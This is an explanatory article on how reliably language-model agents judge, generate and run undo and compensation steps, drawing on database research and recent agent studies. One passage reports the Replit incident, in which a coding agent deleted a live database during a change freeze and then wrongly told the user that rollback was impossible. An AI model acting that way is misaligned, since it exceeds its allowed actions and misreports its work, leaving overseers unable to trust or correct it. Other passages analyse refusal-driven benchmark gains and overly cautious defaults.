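# How reliable are undo and compensation steps generated by language models?

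## What it means to undo an agent's action

An AI agent is a large language model (a program trained on text to generate language) that repeatedly calls a software tool, reads the result and chooses its next call. Agents book travel, issue payments, edit files and change the settings of running systems, and some of these actions have to be reversed because they turn out to be wrong or are no longer wanted. In many designs, a language model also decides whether a reversal is possible, then writes the code for it or picks a tool to do it. The model's reliability at this task matters to anyone who lets an agent act unsupervised, because a mistaken reversal can leave the damage in place or add to it.

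### Tool calls and side effects

A tool call is one request from an agent to a tool, with the tool's name and a set of parameters. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) describes an agent's run as a sequence of steps, each consisting of the context available to the model, the action it took and the feedback it received. Some actions only read data, such as a search for flights, and leave nothing to undo. Others change something outside the model, such as a reservation or a bank balance. These changes are called side effects, and they persist even if the agent crashes or abandons the task.

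Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, illustrate the problem with a trip. An agent books a flight and a hotel, the car booking fails, and the user has paid for two parts of a journey that cannot go ahead. With invented prices and references, the case looks like this:

| Tool call | Outcome | Price | Reference returned | Undo step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
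| book_flight | confirmed | $420 | FL-7Q2K | cancel_flight |
| book_hotel (three nights) | confirmed | $360 | HT-58301 | cancel_hotel |
| book_car | refused, no cars left | $150, not charged | none | none |

The traveller has paid $780 and now needs both bookings cancelled. Suppose the airline gives a full refund until midnight on the day of booking, and the hotel keeps a $40 fee. The hotel normally charges $450 for the room and gave the lower price only because the guest holds flight FL-7Q2K.

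Database researchers knew about this problem long before language models existed. A database transaction is a group of operations that takes effect completely or not at all. In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) used a travel agent's work as an example of a task that the transactions of the time could not handle. Each booking is a finished transaction with another company, so the travel agent cannot simply abort it when the customer cancels the trip. He has to reverse it with another transaction, which Gray called a compensating transaction. Gray thought that most applications already had such transactions and that supplying them was no great burden on the programmer.

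Writing all the recovery code in advance is harder for agents. Perera and colleagues point out that an agent often decides the order of its actions while it is running, so a developer would have to anticipate every path it might take. Having a language model generate the undo steps avoids that work, but it means trusting the model's judgement when something has already gone wrong.

### Restoration and compensation

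An undo step is any action that aims to reverse or offset an earlier tool call. It can be a restoration, which returns the affected state to what it was before the call, or a compensation, which offsets the call without erasing it, as a refund offsets a charge.

Restoration usually relies on captured prior state, a record of the values an action will change, made before the action runs. Gray's database log held the old and new values for each update so that the system could write the old value back. The agent runtime in *L3M* (2026) does something similar with files. Before a file tool writes to a file, the runtime saves the file's old bytes to the storage of Git, a version-control system.

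Exact restoration requires more than a saved copy. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three requirements. Someone must have recorded the prior state in full. The party responsible for the recovery must already be able to write that state back without another person's help. No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A private file with a backup can meet all three. The flight booking fails at least two, because the agent cannot edit the airline's database and the airline has already received the booking and taken the money. Cancelling the flight is therefore compensation, even with a full refund.

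Compensation leaves traces of the original action. After both cancellations, the traveller's card statement shows two charges and two refunds, and the traveller has lost $40. Gray compared this with bookkeeping, where accountants correct an error by annotating it and adding a compensating entry, never by altering the books. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, gave the example of a shop that takes back sold goods. The sale may already have triggered an order to the supplier and put the customer on a mailing list. The shop's policy determines whether the return should also cancel that order and whether the customer gets cash or store credit. Compensation therefore has to be designed for each application, and Microsoft's developer guide, *Compensating Transaction Pattern*, warns that it does not necessarily return the data to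 their starting state.

From the outside, an exact restoration is sometimes hard to tell apart from an undo that leaves a small difference. Waghmare and Sufi created a table with self-numbering rows in SQLite, a small database system, and then deleted it. An empty internal table that SQLite uses for the numbering remained. Few users would care, but the deletion did not restore the database exactly, and Waghmare and Sufi treat such cases as ones where somebody has to accept a limited difference.

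Some effects cannot be reversed by either kind of undo. Gray called them real actions, and his examples included cash dispensers and aeroplane wings. Disclosure is another example, since deleting a public message does not make its readers forget it. *L3M* notes that its own undo restores the agent's state but cannot retract what others have already seen. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026), a study of agents that modify themselves, notes that no method of reversing a self-modification undoes its earlier effects on users. Gray proposed deferring real actions until everything else had succeeded. An agent booking a trip can do this by sending the "your trip is booked" email last.

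### Sagas and the order of undoing

The trip is an example of what database researchers call a saga. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) address long-running transactions that hold database resources throughout, delaying shorter and more common transactions. They propose splitting a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones that other work can interleave with. The database system guarantees that either all the smaller transactions complete or compensating transactions run to amend the partial execution. The pattern is now common outside databases. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* applies it to separate services, each performing a local transaction and then triggering the next step.

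A designer who uses a saga gives up an ordinary transaction's ability to hide unfinished work from others. The hotel room is booked while the agent is still looking for a car, so the hotel may turn another guest away, and cancelling the room afterwards does not bring that guest back.

A rollback carries out the undo steps for a series of actions, usually starting with the last action. The order matters, for example, when an agent changes the same setting twice. Suppose it raises a limit from 30 to 60 and then from 60 to 90, saving the old value each time. Undoing the second change first sets the limit to 60 and then to 30, its original value. Undoing the first change first sets the limit to 30 and then to 60, so it ends at the intermediate value even though both undo steps ran without error and used accurate records.

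The order of undoing also matters because some actions depend on others. The hotel's lower price depends on the flight booking. If the agent cancels the flight while the room is still booked, the hotel's system may charge the $90 difference before the agent cancels the room, and a $320 refund would no longer cover the full charge. Cancelling the hotel first avoids this. The recovery procedure of Perera and colleagues sorts the logged actions so that it compensates each one before the actions it depends on.

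Reverse order is the default for undoing actions, but two actions that share no data and no conditions can be undone in either order. Not every failure calls for a full rollback. In Microsoft's example, a customer has booked three flights but can't get a room at a particular hotel. The customer may well prefer another hotel to losing the flights.

### When an undo is correct

In words, an undo is correct if, once it has finished, everything that matters is as it was before the action. A more exact version comes from Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *EvoUndo*, who study agents that change their own tools and settings. Slightly simplified, it reads:

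recovered state = u(m(s), w(s), r)

Here s is the state before the action m, and m(s) is the state after it. The undo step u takes m(s), the captured prior state w(s), and the receipts r, which are whatever the action returned when it ran. The undo step is correct if the recovered state matches s in every respect that matters, for any starting state in which the action is used, not only the one in which the undo step was written.

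Sah and colleagues use a timeout setting to explain why w(s) is needed. Suppose an agent changes the timeout from 30 seconds to 60. The only information the new state contains about the timeout is the number 60, so it would be identical if the old value had been 45. Any undo step that works from the new state alone must therefore give the same answer in both cases, and it will be wrong in at least one. Better reasoning cannot fix this, because the old value is no longer there. A model might guess 30 because it is a common default, and it would sometimes be right, which makes the fault harder to notice. The record must also show whether the setting existed before the change. If it did not, the correct undo deletes it, and writing back any number would be an error.

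The receipts supply information that a record made beforehand could not contain. cancel_flight requires the reference FL-7Q2K, which did not exist until the airline created it. In Gray's earlier proposal, each completed sub-transaction returns the name and parameters of its own compensating transaction, and the system keeps them in a log until they are needed. For the flight, the log entry would be cancel_flight, FL-7Q2K.

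"Every respect that matters" needs a precise definition, because otherwise any mistake in an undo could be dismissed as unimportant. In EvoUndo, each change comes with a declared list of the parts of the state it affects. For the listed parts, the comparison ignores differences such as file timestamps and the order in which a program stores its settings. All other parts must match exactly, so an undo that restores the timeout but also alters an unrelated setting fails. The system also independently determines what the action changed and rejects any list that leaves something out. The check covers only the final state, so an undo that briefly switched off a safeguard and then switched it on again would pass. It also covers only the parts of that state that the designers modelled.

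People have to decide what matters in compensation. The traveller in the example would presumably accept an undo that leaves no reservations and returns $740 of the $780. An accountant reconciling the card statement might need more.

The condition is not enough when another person or program changes the same data between the action and its undo, because restoring s then destroys the later work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, deleting a table the agent had created also erased a row that someone else had since added. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a comparison with s alone would have counted the undo as a success.

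For data that are amounts, Gray described a solution, which is to record the change instead of the old value. Suppose the traveller owed $1,000 on a card before buying the $420 flight, and then bought shoes for $60. Resetting the balance to $1,000 would also erase the charge for the shoes. Subtracting $420 leaves the correct balance of $1,060, and subtraction works whatever else changed the balance in between. Gray added that nobody knew how far this method would extend beyond addition and subtraction.

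For the general case, Korth and colleagues proposed aiming instead for the state that would have resulted if the other transactions had run without the undone one. Compensation is then a plain undo if no other transaction has read the affected data, but otherwise even this target may be unattainable. In their example, 95 of a flight's 100 seats are taken. One customer reserves the last five, the system rejects another who wants three, and the first customer then cancels. The count returns to 95, but without the first booking the second customer would have got three seats and the count would be 98. Korth and colleagues accept this outcome as reasonable although it misses the target.

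### The judgements left to the model

To undo an action, a language model may have to make up to five judgements. In the trip example, they can go wrong as follows.

1. Whether the action can be undone. The model may take a non-refundable fare for a refundable one, or give up on a booking that the airline would have refunded.
2. Which step undoes it. Deleting the trip from the traveller's calendar resembles a cancellation and leaves both reservations standing.
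3. With what parameters. The right tool with the wrong reference may return an error, or it may cancel another guest's room.
4. When and in what order. After midnight the full refund on the flight has lapsed, and cancelling the flight before the hotel risks the extra $90.
5. Whether it worked. "We have received your request" is not a cancellation, and the model may report it as one.

Each of these can fail while the others succeed, and designs differ in how many of them they leave to the model. According to Perera and colleagues, the planning framework SagaLLM uses prompts to find both the compensating operation and its inputs. Their own RAC runs the rollback in ordinary code and uses a model to find the operation and inputs only if no developer has supplied them.

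Small error rates compound quickly. If a model were right 95 times in 100 on each of the first four judgements, and its errors were independent, about 81 undo steps in 100 would be correct. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so this figure is only a rough guide. How many of the other 19 are noticed depends on how well the model, or an external check, detects failed undos.

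## Deciding whether an action can be undone

Before a call, judging whether an action can be undone helps determine whether the agent may go ahead alone. After a mistake, that judgment determines whether anybody attempts a recovery. Before a call, wrongly judging an action reversible is usually the worse error, because it lets through something that nobody can undo, whereas wrongly judging it irreversible causes a delay or a refused request. After a mistake, wrongly judging the action irreversible can do serious harm, since people may give up on data they could have recovered.

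### What the answer depends on

A tool's name is rarely enough to tell whether a call to it can be undone, because the answer can depend on the parameters. Suppose an agent has a tool that edits calendar entries. If the entry is private and the agent has saved the old version, it can restore it completely. If the entry has ten guests, the same tool sends ten people a new meeting time, and some of them may rearrange their day before the correction arrives.

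Whether an action can be undone also depends on the agent's permissions and on timing. Exact restoration, as Waghmare and Sufi define it, requires both a full record of the prior state and permission to write that state back. An agent that removes its own account from a list of administrators may be unable to restore the list, even if it knows exactly what the list contained. In the trip example, the same call to cancel the flight brings a full refund only until midnight.

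Even identical calls can have different results. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into a web form, closed the tab without saving, and reopened it with the browser's restore function. Text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a rich text editor was lost in all three. The browsers ran under different settings and automation methods, so the choice of browser may not explain the difference, but labeling "close tab" as always reversible or always irreversible would be wrong in some of these cases.

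Parameters are also easy to overlook. A database query that begins with SELECT looks read-only, but it can call a function that changes data. When Waghmare and Sufi reviewed a set of tools with AI assistance, one suggested rating listed a browser's search tool as having no effect, even though the tool has an option that writes the results to a file.

### The Replit deletion

A model can also be wrong about whether a recovery method will work. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's post of 19 July, in which he wrote that the agent had told him a rollback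 was impossible and claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion and announced improvements to the rollback system. Lemkin's own account is the source for the exchange about recovery. He suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about which recovery options existed. Either way, the correct answer depended on how Replit kept old versions of the database, and the deletion command contained no information about that. Lemkin later told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent if he had known then what he had since learned.

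This incident explains why some designers prefer to have people declare in advance which actions can be reversed, so that the model doesn't have to work it out mid-task. A single incident is not enough to estimate an error rate, however.

### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes for such declarations and suggest a policy for each. The examples here apply the classes to the trip.

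| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since no outside state changes | Act alone | Searching for flights |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded prior state that no outsider has seen | Act, then notify | Editing a private itinerary with a saved copy |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited and knowable cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Booking a hotel room with a $40 cancellation fee |
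| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Making a booking that only the airline's staff can cancel |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery or compensation exists | Never act alone | Emailing the itinerary to a client |

A call with several effects takes the class of its worst effect. Each tool starts with a class for its broadest effect, and an ordered list of rules can lower that class for particular parameters. A rule must recognise a narrow form that is known to be safe, not just the absence of an obviously dangerous word. A call that matches no rule keeps the starting class. An operator can also lower a private file edit to R1 by saving the old contents first, but if the save fails, the original class applies again. No operator can lower the class of a disclosure while it remains a disclosure.

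The program that applies these rules uses no language model. It gave the expected class in all 738 of Waghmare and Sufi's checks, but they derived the expected answers from the same rules. The checks therefore show that the program follows the rules but don't test whether the rules are right.

Actions that send notifications are among the harder ones to classify. Sending content to outsiders on purpose is R4, even if the sender can delete the message later. When a change merely triggers a notification, Waghmare and Sufi ignore the notification and classify the change itself. One reviewer could therefore rate moving the meeting with ten guests as R4 because they see the invitations as the purpose of the call, while another could rate it R1 because they see the invitations as a by-product.

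A simpler alternative is to assign each tool a fixed class. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) sort actions into four classes, which amount to read-only, reversible, compensable and irreversible. They then calculate what share of a task's tools are read-only or reversible, and treat this share as known before the agent starts, so a designer can compare tasks in advance. This supports their main argument that only better tools can make an agent's work easier to revise, since even a better model cannot unsend an email. Their recovery method matched the quality of restarting the task while wasting 14.6 times fewer steps.

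The weakness of Zhai and colleagues' method is that its labels are fixed. They label creating and deleting a file as an exactly reversible pair, but deleting the file would also destroy anything someone else had since written in it. The method runs whichever undo the label specifies, so a wrong label leads to a wrong undo. The tools in their tests were simulated and came with labels attached, so the results do not measure how well anyone could have assigned the labels.

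### Tool annotations as evidence

Many tools already carry some information about risk. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which servers offer tools to agents, lets a server attach four optional hints to each tool. The hints indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive or only add something, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with outside parties (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

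None of the hints indicates whether a change can be reversed. Sending an email destroys nothing, yet the sender cannot take it back, while a deleted file may be fully restorable from a backup. Each hint also applies to the whole tool and cannot vary with the parameters of a call. A server can falsely label a tool that deletes files as read-only, so the maintainers say client software should not trust hints unless they come from a trusted server.

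Waghmare and Sufi compared these hints with their own classes. With AI assistance, they drafted labels for 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. They labeled 333 tools R0, 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4. They then converted the hints into classes by a fixed rule. A read-only tool became R0, and any other tool that deals with outside parties became R4. The remaining tools became R3 if destructive and R1 if not.

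The draft labels could be compared with the hints for 481 tools, and the two differed for 118 of them, or 24.5 percent. The hints gave a higher class than the draft label in 85 cases and a lower one in 33. Ten tools with a draft label of irreversible had a read-only hint. All 13 tools labeled compensable (R2) differed, because the rule for converting hints to classes never produces R2.

The 24.5 percent measures how often the hints and labels disagree, not how often the hints are wrong. Nobody had established the true class of each tool, so either the hint or the label may be wrong when they disagree, and both may be wrong even when they agree. Part of the disagreement also comes from the conversion rule, and a different rule would have given a different count.

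A check of the draft labels also does not establish their accuracy rate. Sufi, a co-author, reviewed 150 tools and gave a class to 148 of them. His class matched the draft label for 75, or 50.7 percent, and was higher for 67 and lower for six. He approved ratings proposed by an AI system in batches for 139 of the tools, so the review was not independent. The sample was also unrepresentative because it included every R1 and R2 tool, and these made up about a third of the sample but only 9 percent of the registry. Some of the differences between his classes and the draft labels came from assumptions about, for example, who has to carry out the recovery and whether an outsider might have seen the change.

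By the published counts, the review matched 58 of the 68 labels at the two ends of the scale (R0 and R4), but only 17 of the 80 in between. Of the 31 tools labelled exactly restorable, it confirmed the label for one. It seems much easier to tell that a search changes nothing, or that a sent message can't be unsent, than to tell whether a particular change can be undone.

*When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), a separate audit of MCP tools, found a similar boundary. A human check of 60 tools produced five disagreements over whether a tool was destructive. All five concerned actions that the annotators judged reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project.

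Many tools have no annotation to consult. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 2,766 tools on randomly chosen servers and found that 58.8 percent had no hints. Nearly every server annotated either all of its tools (72 servers) or none of them (122 servers). *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) took a census of 98,291 tools and found the destructive hint on 65.8 percent of them, but mostly on read-only tools, where it has no meaning. Only 12.9 percent of all tools had a destructive hint that applied, and 3.1 percent declared a destructive operation. A single large publisher heavily influences the census, which may partly explain why its coverage looks better than that of the random sample.

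### Searching for an undo before acting

Another approach is to search for undo steps before an action is taken and allow the action only if the search finds them. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a program that does this for agents in customer service. For every tool that changes data, a human curator records how its effects can be reversed. Each entry has a confidence w, up to 1, and an entry for a partial reversal also has a loss between 0 and 1.

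| Entry for a tool | Score of the step |
|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses it | w |
| It can reverse its own effect under a stated condition | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool offsets it at some loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| It uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| It sends something to the outside world | 0 |

When the agent proposes a change, the program works as follows.

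1. It rebuilds the current state from the database and the calls already made, without relying on the model's account of them.
2. It looks up the entries that could reverse each proposed call, starting with the last. A language model may draft entries, but these count only after the curator has approved them.
3. If it finds no usable entry, or only entries marking the effect as irreversible, it refuses the call and records the reason.
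4. Otherwise it combines the entries into possible undo sequences and gives each sequence the score of its weakest step.
5. It discards sequences that score below 0.80. If any remain, it selects the one with the smallest total loss and allows the call. If none remain, it refuses.

A curator might be 0.95 confident that cancel_hotel offsets book_hotel, and set the loss at 0.11 because the hotel keeps a $40 fee on a $360 booking. The score is then 0.95 × 0.89, or about 0.85, and the booking goes ahead. If the hotel kept a quarter of the price, the score would be about 0.71 and the program would block the booking. A sequence gets the score of its weakest step, so adding a confirmation email, which scores zero, would reduce the whole sequence's score to zero.

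The program never runs the undo sequence, and the tested version does not simulate the state after the action. The sequence is therefore plausible but not guaranteed to work. If the curator lists a way to reverse a tool's action but omits an irreversible side effect, the program can approve a call it should block.

Kang and colleagues tested the program on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. They used six small and medium-sized models and attempted 150 runs for each combination of model, subject area and safety method. The table shows the average reward, a measure of task success, first without a safeguard and then with POLAR.

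| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3-8B | 0.35 → 0.46 | 0.21 → 0.11 | 0.03 → 0.07 |
| llama-3.1-8b | 0.29 → 0.47 | 0.05 → 0.08 | 0.01 → 0.06 |
| nemotron-9b | 0.28 → 0.39 | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.13 → 0.08 |
| gemini-flash-lite | 0.37 → 0.48 | 0.10 → 0.08 | 0.01 → 0.01 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.53 → 0.45 | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.09 → 0.11 |
| qwen3.5-27B | 0.66 → 0.54 | 0.38 → 0.17 | 0.33 → 0.27 |

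Reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations. The four weaker models showed the clearest gains, on airline tasks, and three of those four gains remained distinguishable from zero in a stricter comparison of matching runs. The two strongest models lost some reward on airline tasks and about half of their reward in retail. More capable agents might also lose reward, but six models are too few to establish a trend.

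The program most often blocked returns and exchanges, which the curator had marked as having outside effects. This probably explains the retail losses, since customers often ask for them, and a customer may want an action that nobody can reverse.

The airline gains are harder to interpret because, as Perera and colleagues explain, an agent can succeed on this benchmark by refusing to act, as long as it leaves no side effects. Kang and colleagues tested a version of POLAR that accepted only exact inverses. The airline tools have none, because rebooking a cancelled trip creates a new reservation number, so this version refused almost every change. It still raised reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full program in the same tests. These results do not show that the search adds anything beyond refusal, though it may. Kang and colleagues also had no independent record of which blocked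 calls would have done harm, so they could not count harms prevented or useful actions wrongly blocked.

Whether an airline agent could act also depended heavily on the threshold, which people had chosen in advance. Among the logged airline decisions for which the program had found at least one possible undo sequence, all passed at a threshold of 0.50, but only 36.6 percent passed at 0.80.

### When nothing is known about a tool

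Any of these methods will have to handle tools that nobody has described. Waghmare and Sufi treat an unknown tool as R4, so the agent needs approval to use it. Under MCP's similarly cautious defaults, a tool without hints is treated as one that may change data, destroy things and reach outside parties, although its maintainers note that client software varies in how strictly it follows this. Such caution can cause unnecessary interruptions. Most of the tools in Waghmare and Sufi's registry were R0, and if undescribed tools are similar, most of the delayed calls would have been harmless.

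Perera and colleagues chose the opposite default for RAC, their recovery system. If RAC finds no compensating tool for an action, it treats the action as having no side effects. Their example is a print command, which has no "unprint" counterpart. They argue that raising an error whenever a compensating tool is missing would disrupt many ordinary tasks. They add that no compensation system can help when an action has side effects but no compensation.

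The R4 default can stop an action before it happens, while RAC's default applies during a rollback, when it is too late to block the action. RAC's default is reasonable for a print command that only displays text, but it doesn't distinguish between an action that changed nothing, one that changed something no tool can reverse, and one that a tool could reverse but RAC failed to find that tool. The last case can be a language model's mistake, since RAC sometimes relies on a model for the search.

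Suppose the model overlooks cancel_hotel during the rollback of the trip. RAC would treat the room booking as having no side effects, cancel the flight and finish without an error, leaving the traveller with a $360 room. RAC also passes a summary of the rollback to the agent, so the agent could make later decisions as if the whole trip had been cancelled.

A rollback could avoid this without stopping at a missing compensator. It could continue with the other undo steps and list the hotel booking as unresolved, unless there is positive evidence that the tool only reads or displays data. Perera and colleagues leave alternatives to future work but mention two: letting the user decide through a setting, or asking a language model whether the action has side effects. Asking a model would mean relying on the judgement of the kind of system that reportedly got it wrong at Replit.

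## When the model writes the undo as code

After judging that an action can be undone, some systems have a language model write the undo step as code, such as a database statement or a request to a web service. An early example is GoEx (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a program that carries out the actions a model proposes and lets a person reverse them after seeing the result.

### How GoEx produces an undo

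When a user requests an action on a web service, GoEx prompts the model to write both the call and a second call that reverses it. GoEx stores these pairs in a table called the reversion set and records whether each reversal worked. If the user later wants to revert an action, GoEx looks for a matching entry and prompts the model for a new reverse call only if it finds none. Developers can also fill the table themselves and restrict the agent to calls with a listed reversal, so that the model picks a reversal instead of writing one.

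For a database, GoEx gives the model the original operation and the schema, which lists the tables and their columns. Leaving out the rows keeps private data from the model. For files, the model works from a tree of folder and file names. Neither the schema nor the tree contains the old values that an undo might have to restore. GoEx can also test a generated operation and its undo in isolation first, and it offers versioned storage to users who want a firmer guarantee.

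On the package page for Gorilla's *GoEx*, the developers write that reverse calls ensure "execution security". In the paper, however, Patil and colleagues acknowledge that a generated reversal comes with no guarantee, and they did not measure how often the reversals were correct.

### Can the model be wrong only once?

Patil and colleagues offer no guarantee, but their principle is to "allow the LLM to be wrong at most once". If a reversal fails, the table records the failure so that later runs can avoid it.

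However, a single failure can do serious harm. If an agent deletes a customer database and the reversal does not restore it, the new entry in the table may protect the next database but will not recover this one. The limit also applies to each new call separately, so an agent that uses 200 different calls could make a first mistake on every one. Nothing ensures that the model's second attempt at a reversal is better than its first.

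The principle also depends on someone noticing the failure. An undo can run without an error and still leave the wrong state. The table would then list it as a success, and GoEx would use it again.

Deciding when two calls are the same is also hard. Patil and colleagues give the example of a tool that sends Slack messages and one that deletes them. Recording that deleting reverses sending isn't enough, because the number of messages to delete may be a parameter. If the table matches calls by name alone, it may reuse a one-message reversal for five messages, but if it matches every parameter, almost every call is new and the table rarely helps. Patil and colleagues leave this choice to developers. Even an exact match can fail, because the right undo may depend on data that aren't in the call.

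### An example in SQL

Suppose a shop stops serving one region and its agent has to deactivate the customers there. The agent runs this statement in SQL, the standard language for databases:

```sql
UPDATE customers SET status = 'inactive' WHERE region = 'north';
```

The region has 300 customers, and 40 of them were already inactive because they had closed their accounts. The shop then changes its mind. A model that has only the statement and the schema could plausibly write this undo:

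```sql
UPDATE customers SET status = 'active' WHERE region = 'north';
```

The database reports 300 updated rows, as many as the original statement matched, but the undo has reopened 40 closed accounts.

A correct undo needs a copy of the old values, which the agent has to make before the update:

```sql
CREATE TABLE undo_north AS
  SELECT id, status FROM customers WHERE region = 'north';
```

The undo then writes each customer's own status back:

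```sql
UPDATE customers
SET status = (SELECT undo_north.status FROM undo_north
              WHERE undo_north.id = customers.id)
WHERE id IN (SELECT id FROM undo_north);
```

| Point in time | Active | Inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action | 260 | 40 |
| After the action | 0 | 300 |
| After the plausible undo | 300 | 0 |
| After the undo from saved values | 260 | 40 |

This version reports 300 updated rows too, so the count can't be used to tell the right undo from the wrong one. Some database tools give more detail. MySQL's command-line client, for example, prints both how many rows a statement matched and how many it changed. The original update would show 300 matched and 260 changed, while the plausible undo would show 300 for both. The mismatch is a sign that something is wrong, but it doesn't identify the 40 customers affected.

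The saved copy will be out of date if someone changes a customer's status between the copy and the update, so the agent should lock the rows before copying them. Restoring the copy can also overwrite changes made after the update, as any restoration can.

The agent could also have made the original update easier to reverse. In PostgreSQL, a statement can return the ids of the rows it changed. If the agent had updated only the active customers and kept the 260 ids, setting those customers back to active would have been a correct undo.

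This kind of preparation works on real databases. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) wrote 22 scripted mistakes, including mass updates and deletions, and ran them on four relational database systems without a language model. Using each vendor's minimum recommended backup, they recovered every protected row that the mistakes destroyed.

### Four kinds of error

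The example of the 40 customers is a case of lost information, in which the action destroys something the undo needs. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a command deletes an entire database and neither the command nor the remaining data contains enough information to reconstruct it.

Another error is to ignore the state in which the action ran, because the correct undo can depend on it. In SQL, an agent can use `CREATE TABLE IF NOT EXISTS` to create a table only if it does not already exist. If the table is new, the correct undo deletes it. If the table was already there, the action did nothing, and the same undo would destroy data the agent had never touched. PostgreSQL prints a notice when it skips the creation, but the undo has to use that information. A reversion set could match every parameter of this call and still supply the wrong undo.

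An undo can also miss side effects. The shop's database might have a trigger (a rule that runs automatically when certain data change) that cancels a customer's newsletter when the account becomes inactive. Restoring the status column would leave the newsletters cancelled. The undo may have side effects of its own, too. If another trigger sends a welcome email to every customer who becomes active, reversing the update would send 260 of them.

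The last error is wrong scope, where the undo changes more or less than the action did. One of Gorilla's example prompts for GoEx is to add 500 to every user's bank balance. Subtracting 500 from each balance reverses this, as in Gray's method for amounts. But if a new user has joined since, subtracting 500 from everyone also takes 500 from that user, who never received it.

When Kaya and colleagues let small language models operate databases, some commands hit the wrong target. On Valkey, a system that stores data as key-value pairs, 57 trials ended in permanent losses. In 23 of these, a command intended to clear test data instead emptied the live data, which was in the database where every connection starts. These were original actions, but a command written as an undo could hit the wrong target in the same way.

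A stronger model might make fewer of these mistakes. It could check for triggers before writing the undo, or select customers by id instead of by region. But it still could not recover lost information, as with the overwritten timeout, so the agent has to save the old values before it acts.

### Preparing the undo before the action

Lyu and colleagues build this timing into their tools. CoAgent coordinates several agents that work on the same systems at once, and it sometimes has to reverse one agent's changes so that they take effect in the right order. Each tool that changes something therefore has three parts:

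1. The first part runs just before the action and saves whatever the undo will need. For deleting a database, it saves the structure and all the rows.
2. The second part carries out the action.
3. The third part is a script that restores the earlier state from the saved material.

When an agent asks for an action that no existing tool covers, a language model writes a new tool, including the script that reverses the action. CoAgent marks tools that send outside mail or make payments as unrecoverable and delays calls to them until the agents ahead in the order have finished.

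In a test with 71 tasks on a computing cluster, the model wrote 12 tools that change something, and all 12 had a runnable undo script. A script that runs may still restore the wrong state, as the customer example shows, and Lyu and colleagues do not report how often the scripts restored the earlier state exactly. The model that writes the tools is allowed to read the cluster but not change it, so it cannot test a script there.

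A service's developers could write the undo instead of the model. *NaSh* (2025), which describes a command shell operated in ordinary language, proposes that they provide a matching undo routine for every call to the service. Each response would also carry an "undo context" with any deadline for reversing the call and the information needed to start the undo. A service that relies on several others would combine their contexts, for instance by passing on the earliest deadline. The model would then have much less to guess, but only with services whose developers do the extra work.

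### How often generated undos fail

GoEx and CoAgent show how to generate an undo but give no error rate. Such error rates are scarce. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, concludes that rollback is the operation researchers have built least. EvoUndo, whose definition of a correct undo appears earlier, does give error rates for agents that modify their own tools and settings.

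Sah and colleagues gave 600 tasks to gpt-oss-120b, a language model from OpenAI, with one attempt at each and no worked examples. For each task, the model had to write a modification, a program to save the relevant earlier values, and an undo program. The system then ran each modification and its undo from a range of starting states and accepted the undo only if it worked in nearly all of them.

The modification achieved its purpose in 478 of the 600 tasks. Of these 478, 281 had an undo that passed and 197, or 41 percent, had one that failed. The rate varied enormously with the type of modification:

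| What the agent modified | Modifications that achieved their purpose | Undo failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | 96 | 0 | 0% |
| Tools | 85 | 47 | 55% |
| Middleware (components that process each request in turn) | 76 | 75 | 99% |
| Listeners (code that runs when a certain event occurs) | 100 | 9 | 9% |
| Files and network connections | 61 | 35 | 57% |
| Several of these at once | 60 | 31 | 52% |

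The overall figure of 41 percent therefore depends as much on the mix of tasks as on the model. An agent would have had no failures if it had only changed simple settings, and would have failed almost every time if it had only rearranged middleware.

Sah and colleagues next had the model try to repair the 197 failures. They kept the original modification unchanged, so the model could not make the problem easier by weakening it. They tried four kinds of feedback: a general error message, the raw test output, a diagnosis of the defect and explicit hints. With up to four attempts per task, none of these fixed any of the failures. Having the model write a new undo from scratch, without feedback, fixed six.

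The same four methods had done very well in an easier test. For that test, Sah and colleagues took 120 modifications with a known correct undo and deliberately broke the undo, for example by removing the step that saves the old value. The model repaired between 101 and 117 of the 120, depending on the feedback. But 180 of the 197 natural failures did not fit any category of defect that the researchers had planted. A repair method that does well on artificial errors may therefore be useless for the errors a model actually makes.

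One possible explanation is that language models are bad at working backwards. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) gives this some support. It tests whether models can invert code, and concludes that neither using larger models nor having a model criticise and revise its own answers appears to be enough. But most of the failures in EvoUndo had a simpler cause.

### Two recovery languages

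In EvoUndo, the model can build the undo only from a fixed set of operations, which Sah and colleagues call a recovery language. They compared two such languages.

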